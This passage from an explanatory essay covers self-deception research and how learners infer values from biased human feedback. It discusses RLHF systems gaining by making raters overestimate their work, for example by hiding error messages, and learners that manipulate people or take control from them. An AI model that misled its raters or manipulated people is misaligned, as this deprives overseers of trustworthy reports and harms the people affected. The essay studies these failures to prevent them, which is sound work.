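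### Why a false belief might pay

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. His argument has four premises:

1. People can gain by making others believe something false.
2. Conscious liars give themselves away, for instance through nerves or the effort of keeping two stories in mind.
3. People who believe what they say do not show these signs.
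4. The gain from persuading others can exceed the cost of acting on a false belief.

If all four are true, someone who believes a profitable falsehood can do better than someone who knowingly tells it, and natural selection could favour the capacity for self-deception.

People are poor at detecting lies, which casts doubt on the claim that liars give themselves away. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in the working paper *Deception and Self-Deception*, summarize laboratory studies in which people did only somewhat better than chance, but they argue that these studies may understate what a spouse or a trained recruiter can notice. Even poor detection could deter lying if the penalty is large. If a successful lie gains 100 and a detected one loses 1,000, lying brings an average loss once listeners detect more than one lie in eleven. A self-deceiver may also escape some of the penalty, since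 he can plead an honest mistake.

Whether self-deceived speakers show signs of lying depends on what self-deception is. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser has objected that if part of the mind still holds the truth, as in Davidson's account, the effort of hiding it might produce its own signs. Trivers's argument works better for people who have lost the true belief or never had it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions data in which others rated strong self-deceivers as less trustworthy, the opposite of what his argument predicts.

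Another objection to the idea that self-deception evolved to help people persuade others is that false beliefs can harm the people who hold them. A mechanic who believes his own sales talk will also replace sound brake pads on his own car. McKay and Prelec point out that someone who didn't care about the truth could persuade others just as well and still see the facts accurately. Other critics think self-deception is a by-product of how the mind works and did not evolve for any purpose. A learning system can work without an explanation of how self-deception arose, but it needs evidence on whether people's beliefs shift when they could gain by persuading others.

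### Confidence before an interview

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019), the published version of the working paper, reports two experiments on this with a total of 688 participants. In the main experiment, 288 people took a ten-minute intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn 15 euros later by convincing an interviewer that they had scored in the top two of their group. The others did not yet know about the interviews.

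Everyone then privately reported the probability that they were in the top two. They could win 3 euros under a method that, like a scoring rule, made honest reporting the best strategy. Half of all participants were in the top two, so accurate beliefs would have averaged 50%.

| Experiment | Average belief, expecting an interview | Average belief, not expecting one |
|---|---|---|
| Main (288 people) | 62.0% | 57.8% |
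| Follow-up (400 people) | 60.8% | 54.4% |

The difference in the main experiment was barely significant, and would not have been significant without one participant in the uninformed group who reported 5%. The follow-up is stronger evidence. The plausible range for the effect is about 3 to 9 percentage points when the two samples are combined.

Most of the overconfidence in the main experiment had some other source, since the estimates of people who knew nothing about an interview were already almost 8 points too high. One likely source is the pleasure people take in thinking well of themselves. *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information* found that this pleasure led people to give good news about their performance more weight than bad news.

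The payment for accuracy was a weak test of sincerity. Someone who reported 4.2 points more than they believed would have lost only about a quarter of a cent on average, so some participants may have exaggerated knowingly. The researchers kept the reports confidential and found no sign that people were trying to look consistent to the experimenter. According to the working paper, the effect was larger among participants who thought confidence would help in the interview, but the evidence for this difference was marginal.

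To find out whether confidence persuades, the researchers varied it at random. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball drawn from an urn of 20. The urn held 15 black balls if the contestant was in the top two and 5 if not. Someone who had put their chance of being in the top two at 60% should have raised it to 82% after a black ball and lowered it to 33% after a red one. Two people who had done equally well could therefore enter the interview with very different beliefs about how they had done.

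Each contestant met four interviewers and told each one, in a single sentence, the probability that they were in the top two. Interviewers earned money for judging accurately. Among contestants with the same true result, a black ball raised the interviewers' ratings by 5.7 points out of 100. Ratings rose by about 0.32 points for each extra point of private confidence. Controlling for the stated probability lowered this only to 0.29, so most of the effect seems to have come from how contestants spoke and looked. Most contestants also stated a higher probability than they privately believed, so ordinary lying continued alongside any self-deception.

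These results support the link from confidence to persuasion, but the confidence came from a ball, not from self-deception. If both kinds of confidence persuade equally well, the 4.2 points of confidence that people gained by expecting an interview would raise their ratings by only 1.3. In the follow-up, contestants who knew about the interview when they reported their beliefs performed no better in it than those who learned of it afterwards. Those who learned of it afterwards seem to have become more confident too once they heard.

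It is also unclear whether confidence persuades skilled listeners. Some interviewers in the main experiment took a short course in spotting lies, but only 7 of the 48 contestants they met had received misleading feedback. That was too few to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of ability.

### Choosing what to check

People can reach a convenient belief by controlling what they find out. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, gave people 30 general knowledge questions. Half the participants first wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and then estimated their own scores for money. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order, and nobody knew about the second task until they had finished the first. Some participants could check whether ten answers of their choice were right.

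Participants who had to persuade first tended to choose answers that brought them better news, and they thought they had scored higher. More confident people also wrote more persuasive essays. But these participants estimated their scores after writing, so the essay itself may have helped convince them that they had done well.

A mechanic can mislead himself like this even if he reads every measurement correctly. Suppose his gauge gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, independently on each try, and he measures until it shows wear, up to five times. He will then find wear in 23% of sound pads instead of 5%. With the original prior of 0.2, the chance that the pads really are worn after he says "replace" falls from 0.83 to 0.52. The customer can uncover the problem by asking how many times he measured, but not by asking whether he is sincere, since he can truthfully say that the gauge showed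 wear.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

In ordinary life it is hard to tell whether arguing for a position changes people's beliefs, because people usually argue for positions they already hold. Debating competitions avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, covering 19 motions.

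The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and then answered a survey just before speaking. They estimated how likely certain factual claims were to be true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one claim was that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated the chance that teams on a given side would win most of the debates in other rooms, and divided money between charities. They could win a prize for accurate answers about the claims and the winners.

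The two groups of debaters held the same beliefs about the facts before they learned their sides. After 15 minutes of preparation, each group's beliefs leaned towards its own side, and the gap between the groups was 7.2 percentage points. Their predictions about which side would win the debates in other rooms also differed, by 5.9 points. Their donations did not clearly differ before the debate but differed slightly afterwards.

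Hearing both sides for an hour did not clearly reduce the gaps. After the debate, the gap on facts was 5.1 points and the gap on winning was 7.9 points, though the researchers measured the gap on winning after the debate only at the two online competitions. At those competitions, the gap on facts was still about 80% of its post-debate size on the second day.

Averaged over the three measures, the effects were about 21% as large as those in earlier laboratory studies. Laboratory researchers may have chosen topics on which people are easy to sway, and journals may have favoured large effects. The gaps on facts and winning were each about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is close to the effect in the interview experiments and larger than the one Soldà and colleagues found.

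At the online competitions, the researchers also set the prize for accuracy at either 5 or 50 euros. The larger prize did not clearly reduce the bias. The gap on facts was almost the same with either prize, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of about 70%. The gap on winning fell from 9 points to 5, but this could have been chance. With the larger prize, biased answers cost each debater about 2 euros on average, compared with judges who had no side to argue. This is better evidence of sincere belief than the interview experiments provide, because debaters who knowingly exaggerated would have been giving up money.

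Debaters with more than the median years of experience were less than half as biased about facts as the others, but just as biased about which side would win.

### One-sided arguments

The debaters' beliefs may have changed because of how they searched for arguments, rather than to help them persuade anyone. They had to look for arguments for their own side, found on average nearly one more argument for it than against it, and may then have failed to allow for that bias in their search. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold a theory of this kind, in which people reason mainly to convince others and convince themselves as a side effect.

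This explanation fits the weak response to money, since people can't correct a bias they haven't noticed, even for a larger prize. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that one-sided arguments accounted for 44% of the effect on beliefs about winning, but only 14% of the effect on beliefs about facts. Something else must have caused most of the effect on beliefs about facts, perhaps including arguments that debaters gave more weight without counting them.

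Neglect of the other side also does not explain why the gaps remained after the debate. By the end, debaters at the online competitions could list 3.5 arguments for the opposing side, up from 2.8. Differences between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters shrank over the same hour, so people were listening. These political differences may have shrunk while the gaps remained because debaters spent the hour defending their assigned side, and many of them were arguing against their own politics.

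Trivers's theory predicts that debaters whose beliefs match their side will perform better. Debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to match their side received slightly higher scores, but the difference was only marginally significant. A theory in which self-persuasion is a side effect could also allow for this advantage, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two theories.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. Someone who has only gathered one-sided arguments might improve by looking for arguments on the other side, while someone whose belief serves a purpose might need a different purpose. Either way, it helps to let people read the evidence before telling them which side they are on. When Babcock and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over a fictitious lawsuit, the pairs disagreed more about a fair settlement if they had learned their roles before reading the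 evidence. A later replication found an effect roughly half as large.

Not every motive changes beliefs. In *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, players could take money from an opponent to stop the opponent from harming them later. They had a reason to think badly of the opponent, but their beliefs were the same as those of neutral third parties. Burro and Castagnetti (2024) found in *The ego is no fool* that people were no easier to persuade about their own abilities than about a random number. The people whose beliefs were studied in these experiments were not asked to persuade anyone else, so the findings don't contradict the debating results. But a learner should not assume that every incentive produces a sincere bias.

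### When the commission changes the belief

In Oktar and colleagues' model of motives, the speaker knows which option is better for the listener, and an incentive affects only what he says. A mechanic who cares only about his customer (a benevolence λ of 1) therefore gives the same advice whether or not he earns a commission. If the commission also affects what he believes, his advice may change even though he still cares only about his customer.

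Take the choice between two brands of brake pad again, with each equally likely to be better. Suppose the mechanic's inspection points to the better brand nine times in ten. If it points to A, an unbiased mechanic would put the odds on A at 9 to 1. One simple way to add self-deception is to multiply the odds by a factor that depends on his pay:

odds he believes = odds from the evidence × exp{γ[R_S(A) − R_S(B)]}.

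As before, R_S is the speaker's reward from each brand, and γ measures how strongly money sways his belief. He then chooses his words by the original rule, but with his belief about the customer's reward in place of her true reward. The commission now affects both his belief and his speech, and benevolence can cancel only the effect on his speech.

The table keeps β, which controls how reliably the mechanic says what serves his aims, at 4. The selfish mechanic has a benevolence of 0.2, and the others have a benevolence of 1. A factor of 1.2 is about how much the odds rose in the main interview experiment, where the shift was from 57.8% to 62.0%. The factor of 9 shows what a very strong bias would do.

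| Mechanic | Chance that A is better after he recommends it | Probability he believes if the evidence points to A | Probability he believes if it points to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, no commission | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Selfish, commission on A affects only his speech | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Benevolent, commission multiplies his odds on A by 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Benevolent, commission multiplies his odds on A by 9 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

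A customer who used the original model would give A a probability of 0.87 after any of the three benevolent mechanics recommended it. She would be far too trusting of the strongly biased mechanic but would lose almost nothing with the mildly biased one.

The experiments therefore give little reason to heavily discount what a well-meaning speaker says, though participants had only minutes to convince themselves. Someone who has worked on commission for years may be more biased than these participants, or unhappy customers may have corrected his bias. Schwardmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Gesche in which a commission for recommending an investment made advisers 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves.

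The last two columns show what the mechanics would report under a scoring rule strong enough to outweigh any gain from lying. The rule makes the selfish mechanic as useful as the honest one. It makes the strongly biased mechanic report 0.99 or 0.50, which are his sincere beliefs but do not match his evidence.

If the customer also knows his commission and how strongly it sways him, she can divide his odds by 9. His 0.99 then becomes 0.90, and his 0.50 becomes 0.10, so she recovers everything the inspection showed. To learn that factor, someone has to compare people with and without the incentive on the same question, as these experiments did. The correction assumes that the commission changed only how he weighed the evidence. If it changed how often he measured the pads, she needs a record of his measurements.

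### What a sincere answer is worth

As with hearsay, a listener has to infer what the speaker believes from what he says, and then infer the facts from that belief. Evidence that the speaker is sincere helps only with the first inference.

Suppose a customer had a perfect lie detector. If the profit-seeking mechanic from the first example said "replace" and the detector showed that he believed it, the chance that the pads were worn would rise from 0.26 to 0.79. For the mechanic who sincerely sees wear everywhere, the chance would stay at 0.28, because he always believes what he says. If only sincere mechanics with a strong bias stayed in business, the detector would be useless.

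Watching what people do with their own money has the same weakness. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research finding that financial advisers privately invested in the underperforming funds that paid them commissions. A client who saw an adviser's portfolio could conclude that the adviser was honest, but not that the funds were good.

Information about incentives remains useful because it bears on both steps, so a customer can discount a commissioned mechanic's advice without knowing whether he is lying or fooling himself. She does need to know which it is to improve his advice. Paying him for accuracy works best if he is lying. If he is fooling himself, she would do better to have him record his measurements before he learns who will do the repair, since changing his pay after he has formed a belief may not change the belief.

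Outsiders can sometimes predict the bias without questioning the speaker. At the online debating competitions, the judges estimated what debaters on each side would answer. They expected the two sides to differ by 10.5 points on facts and 7.7 on winning, and the true gaps were 7.8 and 7.2. They were only moderately good at predicting which motions would produce the largest gaps, so knowing someone's role gives a better estimate of the average bias than of the bias in any one answer.

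## Learning from people whose beliefs are wrong

A customer who knows how strongly a commission sways her mechanic's beliefs can correct for it and work out what his inspection showed. The same approach works for mistakes unrelated to money. If a learner knows what a person believes, it can interpret the person's judgment as a response to that belief rather than to the facts.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which researchers at OpenAI were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of it. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers thought it was holding the ball and approved. A learner that takes their approval literally concludes that people want the hand in front of the ball, while one with a *belief model*, an account of what a person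 thinks is happening, can conclude that they want the hand to hold the ball.

### Scoring what the rater imagines

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out this inference for RLHF, which trains models on raters' choices. Their rater sees only part of what an AI system did, such as a log of its work, fills in the rest, and scores what they imagine. Let *s* be a complete course of events and *o* the part the rater sees. G(s) is how good *s* is by the rater's own values, and B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to *s* after seeing *o*. The rater's score for *o* is

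Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s).

When comparing two logs, the rater is more likely to choose the one with the higher score, and the probability follows the same formula that reward models use. Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it treats each score as a measure of what the system actually did.

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install Python and then NumPy, an add-on that needs Python. An attempt to install NumPy succeeds half the time. The normal log records failures but not successes. A detailed log records both, but the user dislikes reading it.

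Suppose the user gains 1 point from having Python and 5 more from having NumPy, but loses 1 point for a failed attempt and 1 for reading a detailed log of a success. When the log shows only that the assistant installed Python, the rater is 90% sure that it also installed NumPy and gives a 10% chance that it stopped there, so the rater scores the log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5.

| What the assistant did | What the log shows | True value | Rater's score |
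|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tried NumPy without Python and failed | NumPy error | −1 | −1 |
| Installed Python, then failed with NumPy | Python success, NumPy error | 0 | 0 |
| Installed Python and stopped | Python success | 1 | 5.5 |
| Installed both, normal log | Python success | 6 | 5.5 |
| Installed both, detailed log | Both successes | 5 | 5 |

A literal learner concludes that the assistant should install Python and stop, because this appears to earn 5.5 every time, although it actually earns 1. Trying to install NumPy with the normal log earns 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 3, but the literal learner estimates the average as 2.75.

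A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can find the true values from the same scores, as long as the points for each step add up. The rater can't misread the first three logs. The first two show that a failed attempt costs 1 point. Installing Python and then failing scores 0, so Python alone must be worth 1. If *x* is the value of installing both with the normal log, then

0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5,

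which gives x = 6. This learner tries to install NumPy with the normal log, which is the best plan.

A more suspicious rater would not have helped the literal learner. If the rater thought there was only a 10% chance that the assistant had installed NumPy, the unclear log would score 1.5. The literal learner would then choose the detailed log, which averages 2.5, to prove that the work was done. It never chooses the normal log, however much the rater trusts the assistant, because an attempt produces the unclear log only half the time and stopping produces it every time.

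Lang and colleagues call these two failures *deceptive inflation*, in which the system gains by making raters overestimate its performance, and *overjustification*, in which it gives up real value to stop them underestimating its performance. They proved that if each course of events always produces the same log, then whenever standard RLHF goes wrong, it produces at least one of these failures. Neither requires intent, because training favours whatever looks good to raters.

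### What the rater's choices cannot settle

Even a perfect belief model may leave several possible sets of values that would all produce the same choices. Lang and colleagues proved that another valuation G̃ fits the rater's choices as well as the true G whenever

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where *c* is any constant and G′ averages to zero, under the rater's beliefs, for every log. The constant is harmless because it raises every plan equally. G′ also has to be a sum of rewards for individual steps, and in the NumPy example no G′ except zero meets both conditions. The *ambiguity* is the set of all G′ that do.

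In another of their examples, an assistant installs software for a graphics card and can use a command that hides error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log is the same with or without this command. Suppose a success is worth 11 whether or not errors are hidden, and the rater thinks both cases are equally likely. The learner can discover only that the two values average 11. That average fits the true values, but it also fits a value of 1 for a success with the ordinary command and 21 for a success with errors hidden. A learner that settled on 1 and 21 would hide errors.

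Lang and colleagues tested their method on four versions of these two examples, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF did not find the best plan in any of the four. The learner given the rater's beliefs found it in three, and in the fourth it hid errors because of the remaining ambiguity. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, which the researchers attributed to luck.

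A real developer would know raters' beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues proved that if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values. In the NumPy example, a learner that assumed the rater's trust was 80% instead of 90% would value the quiet installation at 6.6 instead of 6 and still choose the right plan. If it assumed 90% and the truth was 50%, it would choose the detailed log, which averages 2.5. That is worse than the best plan but much better than stopping, as the literal learner does. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyzes how errors in a model of the world affect beliefs and, through them, the learned reward.

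### Belief models that only need to cover the truth

Nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of computer commands, so Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. Their belief model lists how strongly each feature is present in what the system did and how strongly the rater believes it to be present. The rater's score is the sum of these believed strengths, each weighted by how much the rater values the feature.

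Suppose a rater gives 3 points for valid code and takes off 5 for a security flaw. Two programs are valid, but each has a flaw. The rater notices the flaw in one and scores it −2, but misses it in the other and scores it 3. A learner that can see both flaws, and knows which one the rater missed, infers that validity is worth 3 and a flaw −5. It can then correct the second score to −2.

A literal learner gets two programs with the same features but different scores. If the value of validity is already given, the value for a flaw that best fits both scores is −2.5. If the rater misses nine flaws for each one they catch, the best fit is only −0.5.

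If the rater never notices a flaw, even the learner with the belief model can't tell how the rater values flaws, because the scores contain no information about them. Any value fits the scores, including a positive one. Raters can therefore miss many flaws, but they have to notice each kind at least some of the time.

The learner also needs a list of the features that people use, which nobody has. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model works if it *covers* the true belief model, meaning that for every set of values the true model can express, the substitute can express one that gives the same true scores and the same feedback. They prove that if the substitute also leaves no ambiguity, any values in it that fit the rater's feedback give the right score to everything the system might do.

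A broader model of people's beliefs is more likely to cover what they think, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity about what they want. Lang and Forré describe a robot hand and a button in a grid of four squares, where the rater can see which column each is in but not which row. The rater wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored. If the learner's model distinguishes every arrangement but gives mirror images the same value, it covers the rater's model and leaves no ambiguity. If the learner drops the condition about mirror images, its model still covers the rater's, but the feedback no longer rules out a reward of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image.

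For practical use, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model, where researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple patterns. The learner would infer how much the rater values each feature from the features the rater believes are present, then apply those values to the features that are actually present. To imitate the rater's beliefs, a developer could show the model only what the rater saw, tell it to think like a typical rater, or use an earlier, less capable version of the model.

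The first method makes sense when the rater lacks information. The other two, which are more speculative, are for raters who see everything but don't understand it. A model that answers like a person may still represent the facts internally as an expert would. Lang and Forré leave all of this to future experiments, and their theory does not yet address what happens when a model only nearly covers the truth.

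### Beliefs about what the system can do

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from people on a different kind of belief, namely what raters think a system will be able to do after training. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the car is still slightly clumsy after training, a learner that follows this preference may send the car off the cliff.

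Dandekar and colleagues found that changing people's beliefs about a system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In their simulations, it was often worse for raters to assume that the system would act perfectly than to judge it by what it could realistically learn. Telling raters how capable the system is may therefore be easier than modelling their mistakes. The study did not test whether a learner could recover people's values from mistaken ratings.

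These methods also assume that raters report what they believe. If a rater misreports on purpose, the score no longer reflects the rater's belief. If raters deceive themselves, their beliefs change with their incentives, so the belief model has to include those incentives.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from errors

So far the learner has been given a belief model and has had to find only the values. It might seem that a learner could find both by watching people for long enough. Armstrong illustrates why it can't in the essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. An agent keeps pressing button 0. If someone else presses a button called X, it switches to button 1, and if they press X again, it switches back. At least three accounts of what it wants fit everything it does:

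- It wants to press button 0, and X works like forced brain surgery.
- It wants to press button 1, and X frees it from an annoying obligation.
- It always wants to press the button it is pressing, and X changes what it enjoys.

Readers of the essay objected that the agent is simpler than a thermostat and may not want anything. One pointed out that a retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses a button, and nobody asks about its values. Armstrong replied that considerations that may be irrelevant sway many human values, as they do the agent's.

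The general result does not depend on the buttons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents their goals, and a *planner* *p*, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all their mistakes. The learner knows the person's *policy* π, meaning what they would do in every situation. A pair fits if

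p(R) = π.

Any set of goals can fit a person's behavior if it is paired with the right planner, meaning a way of turning goals into actions. The person might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, be perfectly irrational and want the opposite, always choosing what is worst for themselves, or act the same way whatever they wanted. More observation can't show which explanation is right, because they all predict everything the person will do.

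Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program for a sensible explanation can also compute the person's behaviour, and a few extra instructions turn that behaviour into one of the three strange explanations. All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

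They argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, but even if it is wrong, simplicity can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one that reverses both the goals and the planner, because the reversal adds only two minus signs.

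Ordinary differences in belief can have the same effect. In their poker example, Alice holds a strong hand, and Bob could beat her only with an unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Instead of giving up the hand, Alice *calls*, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better cards. These goals are opposite, but a learner that knew what she believed about Bob's cards could tell which one she had.

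Developers can use outside evidence to test a learner's model of what people believe about facts. For example, they can ask raters whether the assistant installed NumPy, pay them for accuracy, and check their answers against the computer. This doesn't avoid the theorem completely, since it assumes that raters want the money, but it can show that the belief model is wrong. Developers can't use this method to check what raters ought to value, because no computer records it.

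### Asking people what they value

The impossibility result still applies if the learner asks a person what they value, because what the person would say in each situation is part of their behaviour. The learner needs some reason to think that the answers reflect the person's values.

Labels marking lies or biases can't supply that reason because, as Armstrong argues in *Normative assumptions*, they are human answers too. If the same person provides both the answer and the label, "I was telling the truth just now" adds little support to "I am not racist." If different people label the answers, the learner uses one group's biases to judge another's.

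Armstrong illustrates how much labels such as "bias" and "rational" depend on judgment by comparing three reasons why people might offer different prices for the same product. They may have just heard a random number, or the seller may have insulted or complimented them, either privately or in front of an audience. Armstrong would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. The behaviour is the same each time, but his label depends on whether he thinks the influence should matter to the person.

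Armstrong accepts that every way of training an AI system relies on human answers somewhere, but thinks some answers are better starting points than others. He suggests first teaching the system to recognize important emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, and then having it interpret what they say about their values. This is reasonable, since people may agree more about whether someone looks ashamed than about whether they are biased. But the method still depends on human answers, because someone has to decide which emotions and stories count.

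Armstrong's essay *Using lying to detect human values* proposes a way to get the labels without circularity. A developer would train a lie detector on factual claims and then apply it to claims about values. An experimenter can control what a speaker knows about a fact, for instance by showing them a card and asking them to lie about it, so the labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. Armstrong suggests that people have an internal model of their own values, which feel to them like facts, so lying about either should produce the same signs.

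The proposal depends on that similarity. One reader objected that even if the similarity holds, most people who claim values they don't have are not lying. In the cases he had seen, people believed they were kind or loved animals, and didn't notice when they acted otherwise.

Suppose 100 people say they care more about animal welfare than about the price of meat. Forty of them do, ten are lying, and fifty are sincerely mistaken. A perfect lie detector would remove the ten liars, which would raise the share of true statements from 40% to about 44%. The fifty mistaken people would pass, because the detector checks only whether people say what they believe.

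The objection assumes that behaviour reveals what people really value. Someone who buys cheap meat may care about animals and fail to act on it, just as someone can want an early night and still stay up playing video games. A detector that identifies some false statements still can't determine which of these people are mistaken about themselves.

### When the learner creates the reason to mislead

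The learner can also cause people to misstate their values. Suppose 60% of people are happy, but everyone claims to be happy when someone threatens them with a gun and demands that answer. A learner that takes statements literally concludes that threats raise happiness from 60% to 100%. A strategic reader keeps its estimate at 60%, because a threatened person would claim to be happy whether or not it was true.

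A learner that assumes people are always truthful or rational may threaten them because it thinks they like it. It can explain the answers people give under threat by concluding that they enjoy being threatened. The literal learner has no other apparent reason to make threats. If it thinks that people's answers always reflect values they already have, it can't expect to change those answers by force, and if it knows that threats change answers, it will discount the answers it gets that way.

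Armstrong and Mindermann describe a milder version that could happen now. An AI system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they like the products. To tell manipulation from help, it has to judge the purchases by goals that the advertisements didn't create.

Even a small doubt about whether a person's changed goal counts as their own can be dangerous. Suppose a learner can achieve 10 points for someone by their present goals. It could instead change the person so that they pursue an easier goal, which would give them 100 points by the new goal but only 9.5 by their original goals. If the learner assigns a 1% chance that the new goal counts as the person's own, changing them has an expected score of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is higher than the 10 points for serving their present goals.

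Counting only the goals people had before the learner acted removes this gain. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, a learner that is sure of someone's goals and considers that person irrational could still serve those goals better by taking control away from the person. A rule about which statements and goals count as evidence must therefore be combined with limits on what the learner may do.

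### Which assumptions to add

A learner that infers people's values has to make some assumptions that it can't learn by observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and note that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

The easiest assumption to defend is that people pursue what they want more often than they avoid it. Nobody can prove this from behaviour, but ordinary life would make no sense without it, and it rules out explanations in which people consistently act against what they want. More specific assumptions are harder to defend. The common assumption that people choose better options more often, and err only at random, fails when they repeat the same mistake. A detailed list of mistakes depends on who writes it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans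 and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

A reader of Armstrong's button essay suggested assuming only that people learn. If a small child is offered a cupcake and a cricket fifty times, at first eats the cricket and cries, but eventually eats the cupcake reliably and smiles, the child probably prefers the cupcake. This assumption is good for choices that people repeat and whose results they soon notice. It is weaker for career choices, which few people make many times, and it can mislead when a habit is addictive.

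Unlike repetition, regret is useful for decisions a person makes only once. But regret is a statement or a feeling, so it can be insincere or mistaken, and the learner might cause it. Signs of lying have the same limits, and relying on them also requires evidence that lies about values look like lies about facts. Regret and signs of lying both seem reasonable as evidence to weigh with everything else, but not as definitions of what a person values.

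A learner can more easily justify giving little weight to statements it pressured people into making, because being wrong does little harm. The learner loses some true statements, but it can often ask again without the pressure.

These assumptions will sometimes conflict. A man may say that he cares about animals and show no sign of lying, but buy the cheapest meat every week and express no regret. His purchases suggest that he doesn't care, even though he seems sincere. The same reader suggested showing people a pattern in their own behaviour and watching whether they then do more or less of it. If the man changed his shopping after seeing a list of his purchases, that would be some evidence that he had meant what he said. But the learner would have to present the list carefully, because a list designed to shame him could produce the same change.

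## How language models treat motivated statements

A customer who is unsure about her mechanic's recommendation can describe it to a language model and ask whether to follow it. The model is then the learner. Nobody has given it a formula for discounting a mechanic's advice, so testing it is the only way to find out whether it considers his motives.

### Advice and spied answers

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, ran three experiments, starting with a simple game and ending with real advertisements. In the game, two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and say how many more are blue than yellow. The first player sees clear pictures, while the second sees obscured ones with the same answers and makes a guess. The second player then either receives a number as advice from the first, which may be dishonest,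 or secretly observes the first player's real answer, and can change the guess.

In the cooperative version, both players earn a dollar whenever either is right. In the competitive version, only the player with more right answers earns anything, so the first player has a reason to give bad advice.

In an earlier study by Watson and Morgan, people moved their guesses 34% of the way towards the other player's number when that player gave it as advice and 37% when they had spied on it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also moved less after advice than after spying, and less when the players were competing. The payoffs affected the models more than they affected people. The same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the shapes and colours.

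The models were easier to sway when they reasoned step by step before answering, usually moving more than 60% of the way towards the advice they were given. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can increase trust in what others say, but some of the extra movement may have been sensible. GPT-4o's first guesses were right less than 20% of the time and Claude's about 40%, compared with 55% for people. A player who is usually wrong should move a long way towards the answer of someone with a clearer picture. How far to follow a competitor's advice also depends on how often competitors lie, so the size of the shift alone doesn't show that the trust was misplaced.

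### Recommendations with a stated incentive

The second experiment used Oktar and colleagues' stories, in which advisers with different incentives recommend something. The model rated how good the recommended thing was. In separate conversations, it also rated how much it trusted each adviser and how attractive each incentive was.

Wu and colleagues compared the language model's ratings of the recommended option with people's. They also put the language model's own trust and incentive ratings into the rational model of vigilance and compared the resulting predictions with the language model's actual ratings of the option. This second comparison measures whether a language model that rates an adviser as selfish and well paid consistently discounts the advice, but not whether it is right about the adviser.

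| Language model | Correlation with people | Correlation with the rational model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.55 | 0.35 |
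| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.27 | 0.29 |

All ten models came out between May 2024 and March 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

The first four models judged advice much as people do, but this doesn't show that they were reasoning about what the adviser would have said if the product were bad. In Oktar and colleagues' first large experiment with people, which had a similar design, a rule that subtracted the incentive from the adviser's benevolence did as well as the rational model. A language model could also score well by using such a rule.

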